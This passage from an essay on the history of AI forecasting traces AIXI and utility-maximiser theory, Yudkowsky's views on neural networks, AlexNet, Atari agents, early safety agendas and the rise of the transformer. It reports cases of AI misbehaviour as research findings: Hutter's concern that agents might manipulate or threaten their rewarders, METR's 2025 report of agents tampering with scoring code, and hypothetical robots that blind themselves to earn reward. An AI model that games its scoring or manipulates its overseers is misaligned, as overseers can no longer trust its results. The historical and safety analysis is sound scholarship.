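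Hutter had already written in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He was less worried that AIXI would tamper with the reward signal directly if its reward depended on survival. Tampering was unlikely to help it survive, so he thought AIXI would probably avoid it, as most people avoid hard drugs.

### Forecast or simplifying model?

Omohundro's wording is the best evidence that the early theorists were making a forecast. He attributed the drives to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", and wrote that self-improving systems would represent their goals "as economic utility functions". This is a claim about the internals of future machines, and inspecting such a machine could show it to be false. MIRI's choice of work is further evidence. Four of the six topics in its 2014 agenda concerned agents that reason and pursue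 goals in provably reliable ways, and an organisation that expected large, opaque neural networks would probably have divided its effort differently. MIRI's researchers later added an agenda for machine-learning systems, which Taylor (2016) sets out.

There is also a good case that the ideal agent was only a simplifying model. Nobody expected to build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. Veness and colleagues described it as an "optimality notion", a standard of perfect behaviour that can guide the design of practical systems. Soares and Fallenstein spent much of their agenda on what AIXI leaves out, and wrote that a full understanding of practical systems would have to wait until such systems existed. In an online discussion of the agenda, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one participant compared the study of unbounded ideals to learning the difference between pyrite and gold before building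 a city of gold. Another replied that AIXI behaves qualitatively differently from human-like intelligence.

Defenders of the ideal often limit their claim to an agent's behaviour and leave its internal workings open. They argue that contradictory desires make an agent undo its own work, so the better an agent becomes at getting what it wants, the more it will behave as if it were maximising some utility function. On this view, today's systems do not look like maximisers only because they are not yet capable enough.

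This version is hard to test. If the utility function can be anything, any behaviour maximises one, and even a rock maximises the function "behave like a rock". The claim rules anything out only if utility depends on future states of the world, and some capable agents do not fit that description. Many people will not lie even when it would help them and nobody would find out. They care about the act itself as well as its results, and they can still be effective. A defender could correctly reply that such scruples leave plenty of room to pursue long-term goals, but an agent with reliable scruples is much less dangerous than a paperclip maximiser.

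The claim also sets no threshold for "sufficiently advanced", so no event could prove it false. *The Basic AI Drives* is therefore a forecast about mechanism, which has been wrong so far, while the claim about behaviour was too loose to be a forecast of design. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* originally listed Yudkowsky's use of such arguments among his mistakes, but its author later wanted to add caveats or drop the example, because commenters had pointed out a more favourable interpretation.

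A simplifying model can also fail. Physicists begin with a frictionless slope, then add friction to predict how real objects slide. Some critics say MIRI's researchers hoped to proceed in the same way but got stuck on the first correction, which was to put the agent inside its world. If so, the problem was that the model left out something essential, not just that it was simple.

### Yudkowsky's statements about neural networks

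Yudkowsky's writings of about 2008 are the main evidence on whether early safety theorists foresaw neural networks. In the blog post "Logical or Connectionist AI?", he complained that people were still marketing neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years of "failing" to produce real AI. He explained that "failing" meant only that they had not yet succeeded, and that nothing in particular followed from this. Elsewhere he wrote that he was "no fan of neurons", and that a standard trained network resembled biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He did not favour traditional symbolic AI either, and thought it would never lead to general intelligence, however large the computer.

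Yudkowsky (2008) took neural networks more seriously in the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote that they had "grown in power" over decades of slow improvement, but that users could not tell how a network made its decisions. He added that their developers had not been thinking about long-term safety. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which mature, powerful, publicly available techniques would combine into an unsafe AI, but could not be used to build a safe one without redoing three decades of work.

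Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in an online exchange that Yudkowsky had simply been wrong. He asked readers to compare how likely Yudkowsky would have been to write what he did if he had expected neural networks to work and if he had not. Turner thought that someone who had anticipated the modern revolution in neural networks would have been unlikely to write it.

One defender answered that the blog post mocked people who chose an approach by its slogan. It also described a neural-network robot with enthusiasm. Another critic pointed out that the robot's network had only about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation. Yudkowsky liked it because its builders knew exactly how it worked, which is not true of a modern language model.

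The defender also argued that the networks of 2007 did not point to modern AI, because other ingredients were still missing. A comment on *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* similarly argues that the way the units are organised matters, and that nobody would have reached AGI just by making an old network wider. This is right about architecture. Turner replied that it hardly matters whether the old networks would have worked unchanged, since nobody thought they would, and that he was asking whether neural network research was a promising direction. The defender conceded that the record counts against Yudkowsky's judgement of what would work, though not necessarily his judgement of what could be made safe.

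They also discussed whether Yudkowsky might have seen the potential of neural networks and kept quiet to avoid encouraging dangerous research. Turner was unimpressed, because anyone with such a secret can publish a hash of the prediction, a short code that reveals nothing at the time but later proves what they wrote. Turner thought the lack of a hash should slightly lower people's opinion of a forecaster. The defender preferred to mark down only people who make wrong predictions, not those who stay silent. This choice matters for any historical scorecard, because most researchers before 2012 left no clear prediction about neural networks.

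The essayist Gwern Branwen defends Yudkowsky differently. He says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and objected mainly that they would be very hard to make safe. In Branwen's view, Yudkowsky and nearly everyone around him, including Branwen, misjudged the timing because the neural networks of 2008 were astonishingly unimpressive.

The texts show that Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to lead to general AI soon. They do not show that he thought it impossible, and he gave no probabilities. The nightmare scenario deserves some credit for identifying the opacity of neural networks, which now causes safety researchers so much trouble. But it was a fear rather than a forecast, and it also gave evolutionary programming as an example. It shows that someone could identify a safety problem with a family of techniques without knowing that those techniques would become dominant.

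In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky admitted a more specific mistake. He said he had thought that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to AGI, but that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone further than he expected this approach to go. His admission shows that he underestimated the approach even after it had begun to succeed, though it does not settle the argument about 2008, when there were no transformers.

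Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, remembers that its staff in about 2010 were not confident about how AI would arrive. They expected it to require at least some new insight into how intelligence works, and did not think the likeliest path was to apply more computing power to a slightly modified old method. He considers humanity "unlucky" in three ways:

- AI began to work very well early, which left less time to learn how to make it safe.
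- It worked for reasons other than new insight into reasoning, so progress in AI did not help people to understand alignment.
- The methods that worked are more opaque than most earlier ones.

The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a similar complaint that researchers once looked for a theory of cognition, while engineers now train enormous networks without one. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, MIRI's staff expected progress to come from "insight", but much of it came from "grind". Calling this "unlucky" is generous, because Moravec's argument for scale had been available since 1976.

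### What developers built instead

A language model contains no utility function that anyone wrote. Its developers choose the error that training reduces, but use it only to adjust the weights. When the finished network answers a question, it gives probabilities for the next word, then repeats the process once a word has been selected and added to the text. It does not calculate the error or compare the scores of possible futures. A reasoning model can write out several plans and compare them, which is closer to what AIXI does, but it compares them in text rather than with a formula.

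Turner has argued against treating the explicit reward used in reinforcement learning as the model's utility function. In the methods commonly used for language models, a reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. The trained model may never represent the reward or pursue it, just as a dog that has learned to sit for biscuits may sit when there are none. His argument does not apply to a program that searches through future moves for the highest score, as the Pac-Man agent did, because such a program is maximising that score.

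In his discussion of tool-like AI in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a software-writing system whose user supplied a formal criterion for success. The system might meet the criterion in a way the user never intended, or take over resources to search for a solution. Programmers now describe what they want in ordinary language, and the model usually interprets their requests correctly. It can still misunderstand or cheat, but the user does not have to express every request mathematically.

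Learning from human data has also changed a related argument. Bill Hibbard had proposed that AI could learn what makes people happy from their faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such a goal might fill the world with tiny smiling faces. The AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that neural networks now learn complicated concepts, faces included, without producing crude imitations. One reply is that Yudkowsky's example already allowed for a very realistic sculpture of a face. An AI can have an excellent idea of what a face looks like, or even of what people value, and still not act on their values. Grace's observation makes it more plausible that designers can give a machine a good description of human values, but it is less relevant to whether the machine will act on them.

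### Where the maximiser picture fits

The prediction half of AIXI has held up best. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents Solomonoff's method, which supplies AIXI's predictions, as an incomputable solution to all problems of passive prediction. A language model in pre-training also predicts passively, and Mahoney's link between prediction and compression gives a way to test how general its predictions are. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, used DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to compress images and speech. Although trained mainly on text, it compressed samples of images to 43 per cent of their original size and speech to 16 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the standard image format PNG and 30 per cent for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the savings,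 but they still suggest that a good predictor of text acquires some general ability to find patterns, as one would expect from the theory.

There is also some evidence of coherent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, published in 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for inconsistency, and modelled the chance of choosing x over y as

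P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores one point more than y and each variance is 0.25, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time. The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

This is roughly the trend that Omohundro's argument implies, but the cause may be different. He expected systems to make their own goals consistent to avoid waste, whereas these models acquired their preferences in training and may partly be reproducing consistent opinions from text. The test also forced them to choose, and consistent answers do not show that a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

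*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported that agents built on models such as OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code that timed or scored their work, which could earn them high scores without doing what the task asked. Hutter and MIRI's researchers had worried about similar behaviour, in which an agent turns from the task to the source of its score. The early theorists were partly right about the behaviour but wrong about the mechanism, since no one had given these agents an explicit utility function. Cheating on some test tasks also falls far short of having a single fixed goal that governs everything an agent does, which the argument about paperclips requires.

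## Deep learning's breakthrough and the forecasts of 2012 to 2016

AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the object in a photograph. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, as they describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), an updated version of their 2012 paper. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph and failed only if all five were wrong. AlexNet failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs and the runner-up on 26.2 per cent. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single network without that extra training failed on 18.2 per cent, which would still have won easily.

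### Old parts in larger quantities

AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, and its main ingredients were familiar:

- Convolution: a small filter slides across the image and uses the same weights everywhere, so a network that can detect an edge in one corner can detect it in any other. LeCun had built such networks by 1989. AlexNet's first layer needed about 35,000 weights. A separate weight for every possible connection would have taken about 44 billion.
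- Backpropagation: this algorithm works backwards from the output to find how the error depends on each weight. Several groups discovered in the 1980s that it could train networks with multiple layers.
- Graphics processors: these chips, designed for video games, do many calculations at once. Researchers had trained networks on them before, as Legg noted in 2009. AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming cards.
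- A large labelled dataset: earlier collections mostly held tens of thousands of images.

The dataset, which Krizhevsky and colleagues call the "essential missing ingredient", was new only in its size. Graphics processors had also become fast enough to make use of it. Two smaller parts were recent: the function max(0, z) and dropout. The function let a small test network learn six times faster than an older function did. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

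Most computer-vision researchers at the time thought people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The contest result was hard to dismiss because every entrant faced the same test and the margin was large. On the 2010 contest's images, other methods had cut the best error from 28.2 to 25.7 per cent in about two years, and AlexNet cut it to 17.0. Over the next year or two, the field switched to deep networks.

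This account of why the result mattered dates from 2017, but the 2012 paper already contained two good forecasts. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results simply from waiting for faster graphics processors and bigger datasets. By 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three, though deeper networks and other technical advances also helped. The second forecast was that training on unlabelled data would help, especially if computing power grew faster than the supply of labels. This condition later held for language models, but the researchers were thinking of images and hoped to move on to video.

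Even committed supporters of neural networks could be pessimistic about general AI. Paul Werbos, one of the originators of backpropagation, ran a programme at the US National Science Foundation that gave LeCun and Andrew Ng $2 million for networks that learned directly from images. In *When will AI reach human-level intelligence?* (2012), which he posted a few weeks before AlexNet's victory, he praised their record-breaking results and recalled that opponents had threatened to sue him over the grant. Yet he thought the chance of AI matching a mouse's general intelligence by 2100 was somewhat less than 50 per cent. He considered the work only the first of about a dozen necessary steps, and he expected the money to go elsewhere. A mouse's intelligence is hard to compare with that of a language model, which can write software but has no body to steer through a maze. But he was clearly wrong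 about the trend. He extrapolated from forty years of slow progress just before companies began to invest heavily in the approach he had backed.

### Games, translation and Go

Researchers at DeepMind soon combined deep networks with reinforcement learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network to play 1980s video games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. For a situation s and a joystick action a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the player can expect, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, training pushes the estimate towards a target:

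target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the max takes the highest estimated value among the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network's estimate for "move left" is 5. The program moves left and scores a point, and the network's estimate for the best next action is also 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so gradient descent raises the estimate for "move left" a little. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, which Legg had expected to be part of AGI.

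These parts were also old. About twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon better than people by using reinforcement learning and a network with one hidden layer. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go were less successful, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case. Mnih and colleagues suspected that better hardware and deeper networks would make the approach work in other games. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, which makes them poor training data, so their program stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them.

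The method used the same design and settings for all seven games, and it beat earlier learning programs on six and a human expert on three. Each game still needed its own training run, and some other Atari games proved much harder. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), success across a set of 57 games came only in 2020.

In language, the important advance was sequence-to-sequence translation, which Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google presented in a 2014 paper. One recurrent network, an LSTM, compressed a sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, and a second turned those numbers into a sentence in another language. According to Turing Post, the system scored 34.8 out of 100 for English to French on a measure of overlap with human translations. A decade later, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) honoured the paper for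 its influence. By then, most developers had replaced LSTMs with transformers.

Sutskever's 2014 talk also contained a broader forecast. As *The Future of AI* (2024) recounts, he proposed that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. A biological neuron that fires a hundred times a second has time for only about ten steps in a tenth of a second, so ten layers of artificial neurons might be enough. This was a good forecast of what trained networks could do, and it did not depend on the LSTM, but it did not cover tasks that take a person more than a moment's thought.

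In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its networks first learned to imitate moves from a large collection of human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. During play, it also searched through possible continuations. AlphaGo's training was closer to that of a modern language model than the Atari agents' training was, because the Atari agents learned without human examples.

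### Game worlds as the expected route to general AI

Many researchers instead concluded from these successes that they should give learning agents richer worlds to play in. In *DeepMind Lab*, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) released a set of three-dimensional environments for research on general AI, built on the engine of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Legg and Demis Hassabis, both founders of DeepMind, were among the authors. An agent saw the world in the first person and received a reward for collecting apples, reaching a goal in a maze or tagging opponents with a laser.

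The case for such worlds was that every known general intelligence had developed in a rich physical environment. Beattie and colleagues thought that an "unknown, but potentially large" share of intelligence came directly from that richness and was unlikely to arise without it. Robots could provide this kind of experience too, but they are expensive and cannot learn faster than real time. The skills they listed for AGI research included vision, dexterity, navigation, planning and exploration, but not language.

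The recurrent network was the standard tool for language. In their conference tutorial *Deep Learning*, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015) presented the LSTM as the main remedy for forgetting over long sequences and called it "heavily used". Their more general advice has lasted better. They named four ingredients of progress towards AI: a great deal of data, very flexible models, enough computing power, and built-in assumptions that suit the structure of the world. They also taught that a network could have any pattern of connections as long as its parts were smooth enough for gradient descent. They included attention in a list of specialised parts, several entries below convolution.

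The expectation about game worlds has been wrong so far. Frontier systems in 2026 acquired most of their general ability from text and other human data, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that the turn to games had been "a misstep". He remembers that almost everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games for several years, and says he always doubted it would lead to AGI. His own project was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. This is much closer to what people use now, but he thinks it was far too early, because an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward.

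To illustrate the problem, suppose a task takes ten correct clicks in a row, with twenty options each time. An agent that guesses at random will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. An agent that already understands web pages well enough to choose correctly 70 per cent of the time will succeed about once in 35 attempts. Training on text can supply that initial understanding. Karpathy had foreseen this kind of agent, but not that it would first need such training.

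Not everyone accepts that the older approach failed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He may be right about later systems, but forecasters in 2016 did not anticipate how far AI would get by learning from text.

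### The safety agendas of 2016

Safety researchers adjusted to deep learning at about this time. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set aside the extreme scenarios about superintelligence and asked how ordinary machine-learning systems might cause accidents. They described five problems, using the example of a robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster.
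- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to decide which objects are rubbish, but can seldom ask their owners.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in an office and behaves dangerously in a factory.

The proposed remedies depended more heavily on the expected design than the problems did. To prevent side effects, for instance, a designer could penalise a robot for any difference between the room's present and original states. But the robot would then try to stop anyone else from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still may be unsafe when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The difference also depends on how the designer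 describes the room, since a spinning fan might count as unchanging or constantly changing. A modern language model has learned from text that people do not want their vases broken, so designers have less need for such a formula.

The concern about reward hacking has held up best, and the agents that METR caught tampering with their scoring code in 2025 are a close software equivalent of the robot that blinds itself. Oversight has become harder as models produce longer and more technical work. Safe exploration is hardly a problem while a model only predicts text, but it becomes one again when developers train agents by trial and error. Amodei and colleagues also correctly expected more autonomy. They thought systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential for harm, and did not foresee that the most general systems would start out as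 text predictors.

Other researchers turned these problems into experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of simple game-like tests for reinforcement-learning agents. Two standard algorithms learned to maximise the observed reward but failed where it differed from what the designer wanted. This was expected because neither algorithm had a way to detect the difference.

MIRI's agenda for machine learning concerned systems further in the future. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited the Atari agents and AlphaGo as reasons to prepare for much more capable learning systems. One of their eight topics was how to make a system recognise that its training examples are ambiguous. They retold a story about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Other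 topics included imitating people reliably, helping a human overseer judge a system's work, and pursuing a goal without going to extremes.

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees strong enough to rule out even one significant mistake after a certain point, and no frontier system has one. Their topics have remained more relevant than this standard because few of them depend on a particular kind of layer. A language model can misread an ambiguous request as easily as a game-playing agent can exploit a glitch.

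### Christiano's forecasts

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who had also worked on the five concrete problems, made the most explicit forecast about design. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. It would come from known kinds of learning algorithm with far more computation and data. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10 per cent.

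This forecast looks good, but Christiano gave only a minimum probability, so it is hard to tell how likely he thought the outcome was. Frontier systems in 2026 are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, as he imagined. The transformer was a new architecture, but it did not come from a new theory of thought. People disagree about whether such systems already count as AGI, and AGI could still need one last missing idea. Even so, Christiano took seriously a possibility that MIRI's staff had thought unlikely a few years earlier. He also saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or by 2026 to 2036, if prosaic AGI was possible at all.

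Christiano thought that prosaic AGI, if it became superhuman, would most likely be trained by reinforcement learning, because other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. He was half right, since reinforcement learning is now a standard stage of training. But he pictured systems that learned games to a superhuman level, or ran a company to maximise its profits. He did not mention the long first stage of predicting human text, which gives today's models most of their knowledge.

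Christiano also guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have put 10 to 20 per cent on the family of designs he called prosaic. If asked only what prosaic AGI would look like, the same person could have put 20 to 40 per cent on it. He used this guess to support his estimate that prosaic AGI was more than 10 per cent likely. The guess is plausible because backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by 1990, but it cannot be checked, and Christiano made it after deep learning had begun to succeed.

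It also requires very little foresight. The AGI-09 survey listed eight possible foundations for AGI, so anyone who considered them equally likely would have given neural networks a 12.5 per cent chance.

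## How the transformer displaced recurrent networks

The LSTM was still the standard network for language when Christiano published his forecast in November 2016. Seven months later, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, and by the end of 2018 transformers had the best results on most tests of language understanding. Nearly all the parts of the design were in print by the summer of 2016, so an outsider needed no secret knowledge to combine them, or to recognise the design's promise once it was published.

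### Why recurrent networks are slow and forgetful

At step t, a recurrent network combines the new word xₜ with its memory of the text so far, a list of numbers hₜ₋₁, and produces an updated memory:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A recurrent network cannot compute its hidden state h₅₀₀ until it has computed h₄₉₉, so even a graphics processor has to work through the 500 steps of a single text in order. Developers can use the chip more fully by training on many texts at once, but few long texts fit in its memory. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had reduced the computation in each step, but pointed out that the steps still had to happen one after another.

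The memory also has a fixed size, so new words tend to crowd out old ones. During training, if the network makes a mistake at word 500 because it misread word 1, the correction has to pass back through every step in between. If each step preserves 95 per cent of the signal, less than 1 per cent is left after 100 steps. The LSTM, introduced in 1997, has gates that let information through many steps almost unchanged, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

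Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length list of numbers in translation systems like Sutskever's was a bottleneck. They trained such a system on sentences of up to 50 words, and its scores dropped steeply as the test sentences got longer. One 40-word test sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker". The system translated the first 20 words correctly but then strayed from the meaning, ending with a phrase about somebody's state of health.

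### Attention step by step

Attention lets a network fetch information directly from any position in a text, so it does not have to carry everything forward from word to word. In a transformer, each word begins as a list of numbers. The network multiplies this list by each of three learned matrices to get three new lists, called the word's query, key and value. The query represents the information that would help to interpret the word. The key represents what a query can match, and the value is what the word passes on when a query matches its key.

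The lecture slides *Attention & Transformers* compare attention to a dictionary in a programming language, which returns a value only if the query matches its key exactly. Attention instead measures how well the query matches every key and returns an average of all the values, weighted by those matches. The essay *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* objects to the name because human attention is selective, while this procedure gives some weight to everything.

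For a word with query q, the weight on word j and the resulting output are

weight(j) = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ weight(j) × vⱼ

Here q · k means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and d is the number of entries in each key. The first formula is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Researchers usually write the calculation for all the words at once, as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

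When a network processes "bank" in the phrase "the river bank", the word's query might be (2, 1). Each key has two entries, so √d is about 1.41.

| Word | Key | q · k | Divided by √d | exp | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.73 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.18 | (0.5, 0.5) |

In this example, the first entry of each value stands for water and the second for money. On its own, "bank" is split evenly between the two. The output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.18 × (0.5, 0.5), or about (0.82, 0.09), so the network now represents "bank" as far more related to water than to money. In a real network, gradient descent sets the matrices that produce these numbers, and single entries rarely have such clear meanings.

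The calculation for "bank" does not have to wait for the result for "river", so a chip can process every word of a training text at the same time. A trained transformer can also process its input this way, but it still generates its output one word at a time.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores to a reasonable size. Keys in the 2017 model had 64 entries, so a typical score for random queries and keys is about 8. If one word scored 8 and another 0, softmax would give them weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the gradients would be almost zero. Dividing the scores by 8 changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

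Swapping "the" and "river" in this example would not change the output for "bank", because the formula does not depend on word order. Vaswani and colleagues addressed this weakness by adding a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

### What the 2017 paper removed

Vaswani and colleagues kept the overall plan of earlier translation systems, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation, but removed the recurrent layers from both. Each of the encoder's six layers has an attention step that mixes information between words and a small ordinary network that processes each word separately. These ordinary networks contain about two thirds of the weights in an encoder layer, so the paper's title, "Attention Is All You Need", is a slight exaggeration. Each layer runs attention eight times in parallel with different matrices, so that each "head"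 can pick up a different kind of relationship between words. With only one head, the translation score fell by 0.9 points.

A transformer connects any two words in one step, however long the text, while a recurrent network takes 50 steps to connect words 50 places apart. But the transformer has to compare every word with every other. If n is the number of words and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each word, the computation in an attention layer grows as n² × d, and in a recurrent layer as n × d². With lists of 512 numbers, an attention layer takes about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-word document.

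The paper compared systems on a standard translation test using BLEU, the measure of overlap with human translations that Sutskever's team had used. GNMT was Google's recurrent system, and MoE was a recurrent system that processed each word with only a few of its many specialised sub-networks. Facebook's ConvS2S used convolution.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training operations | English–French BLEU | Training operations |
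|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.0 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In German, the base model beat every earlier system, using about a third as much computation as the least demanding one in the table. It trained in twelve hours on eight graphics processors. The results were weaker in French, where the base model scored below all the earlier systems. The big model beat every individual network there but not the combined ConvS2S networks, which had used about fifty times as much computation.

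### The precursors

Attention was first used in machine translation as an addition to recurrent networks. In Bahdanau and colleagues' 2014 system, one recurrent network read the source sentence in both directions and kept a list of numbers for each word. Before a second recurrent network wrote each word of the translation, a small scoring network rated all the source words, and softmax turned the ratings into weights for averaging the lists.

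This raised the English–French score from 17.8 to 26.8, and scores no longer fell on long sentences, even those of 50 words or more. A version trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat the old design trained on sentences of up to 50. The network also learned for itself which English and French words corresponded. It translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne" by drawing first on the last English word and then working backwards. A conventional phrase-based system still scored higher overall, at 33.3, but on sentences with no unfamiliar words, a network trained for longer scored 36.2 and the conventional system 35.6.

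The success of combining attention with recurrence probably made recurrence look more likely to last. Attention had dealt with the most obvious failure of recurrent translators, so it was natural for LeCun and his co-authors to imagine in 2015 that the two would continue to be used together.

In 2016, Google researchers tried attention without recurrence on a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*). According to *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018), the program scores every word of one sentence against every word of the other and uses softmax to build, for each word, a blend of its closest counterparts. A small network then compares each word with its blend,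 and the program adds up the comparisons to decide.

The program ignored word order, yet it set a record on the standard test with almost ten times fewer weights than earlier systems. Its score improved further when Parikh and colleagues let the words within each sentence attend to one another and added a little information about order. This was very close to the central idea of the transformer, a year before the transformer appeared. But the task may have made the result easy to dismiss. It can often be solved by matching words, such as "asleep" in one sentence with "awake" in the other, and success at that is weak evidence that a program could write a fluent paragraph.

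At least one person, Jakob Uszkoreit, made the connection. He co-wrote the 2016 paper, and a note in the transformer paper credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the words of one text attend to each other.

Other teams had already replaced recurrence with convolution. DeepMind's ByteNet appeared in October 2016 and Facebook's ConvS2S in May 2017, a month before the transformer. A convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring words, so distant words can affect each other only through a stack of layers. The number of operations needed to connect two words grows in proportion to the distance between them in ConvS2S, and more slowly in ByteNet. ConvS2S already processed all the words of a sentence in parallel, marked their positions with learned numbers and used attention between the source sentence and its translation. Replacing its convolutions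 with self-attention would have produced something like a transformer.

Jürgen Schmidhuber has claimed a much earlier precedent in his "fast weight" networks of 1991. According to *Attention & Transformers*, a slow network in this design reads each input and produces a key k and a value v. The program stores the pair by adding it to a matrix W, and a query q later retrieves a blend of everything stored:

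W ← W + v kᵀ

output = W q = Σ v (k · q)

Suppose the program has stored the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). The query (1, 0) then gives 5 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 5, the right answer. This calculation is the attention formula without the softmax, and to that extent the algebra supports Schmidhuber's claim.

The missing softmax makes a practical difference. All the key-value pairs share one matrix of fixed size, so a third key in this example would have to overlap with at least one of the others, and the stored values would interfere. A transformer keeps every key and value separately, and softmax can strongly favour the best match. As the slides say, the 1991 design never reached a large scale, but the computers of the time gave it no prospect of doing so. Schmidhuber himself went on to co-invent the LSTM. His early work shows that the mechanism was conceivable in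 1991, but not that anyone then could have known how important it would become.

Researchers could realistically have combined the components of the transformer in the second half of 2016. Attention was two years old by then. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that signals can bypass the layer, had appeared in December 2015 and made deep networks much easier to train. Layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network at a steady scale, followed in July 2016. Teams at Google, Facebook and the University of Montreal had the skills and nearly all the components. The actual delay was about a year, so no team had room to build the transformer much earlier than it appeared.

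This particular combination would have been harder to predict than to build. In 2016 researchers were also trying recurrent networks with external memories, convolution with attention, and recurrent networks with increasingly complex gates. A careful forecaster could have said that recurrence might not last because it made poor use of the parallel power of graphics processors, but that argument favoured convolution as much as attention.

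### How obvious the winner was in 2017 and 2018

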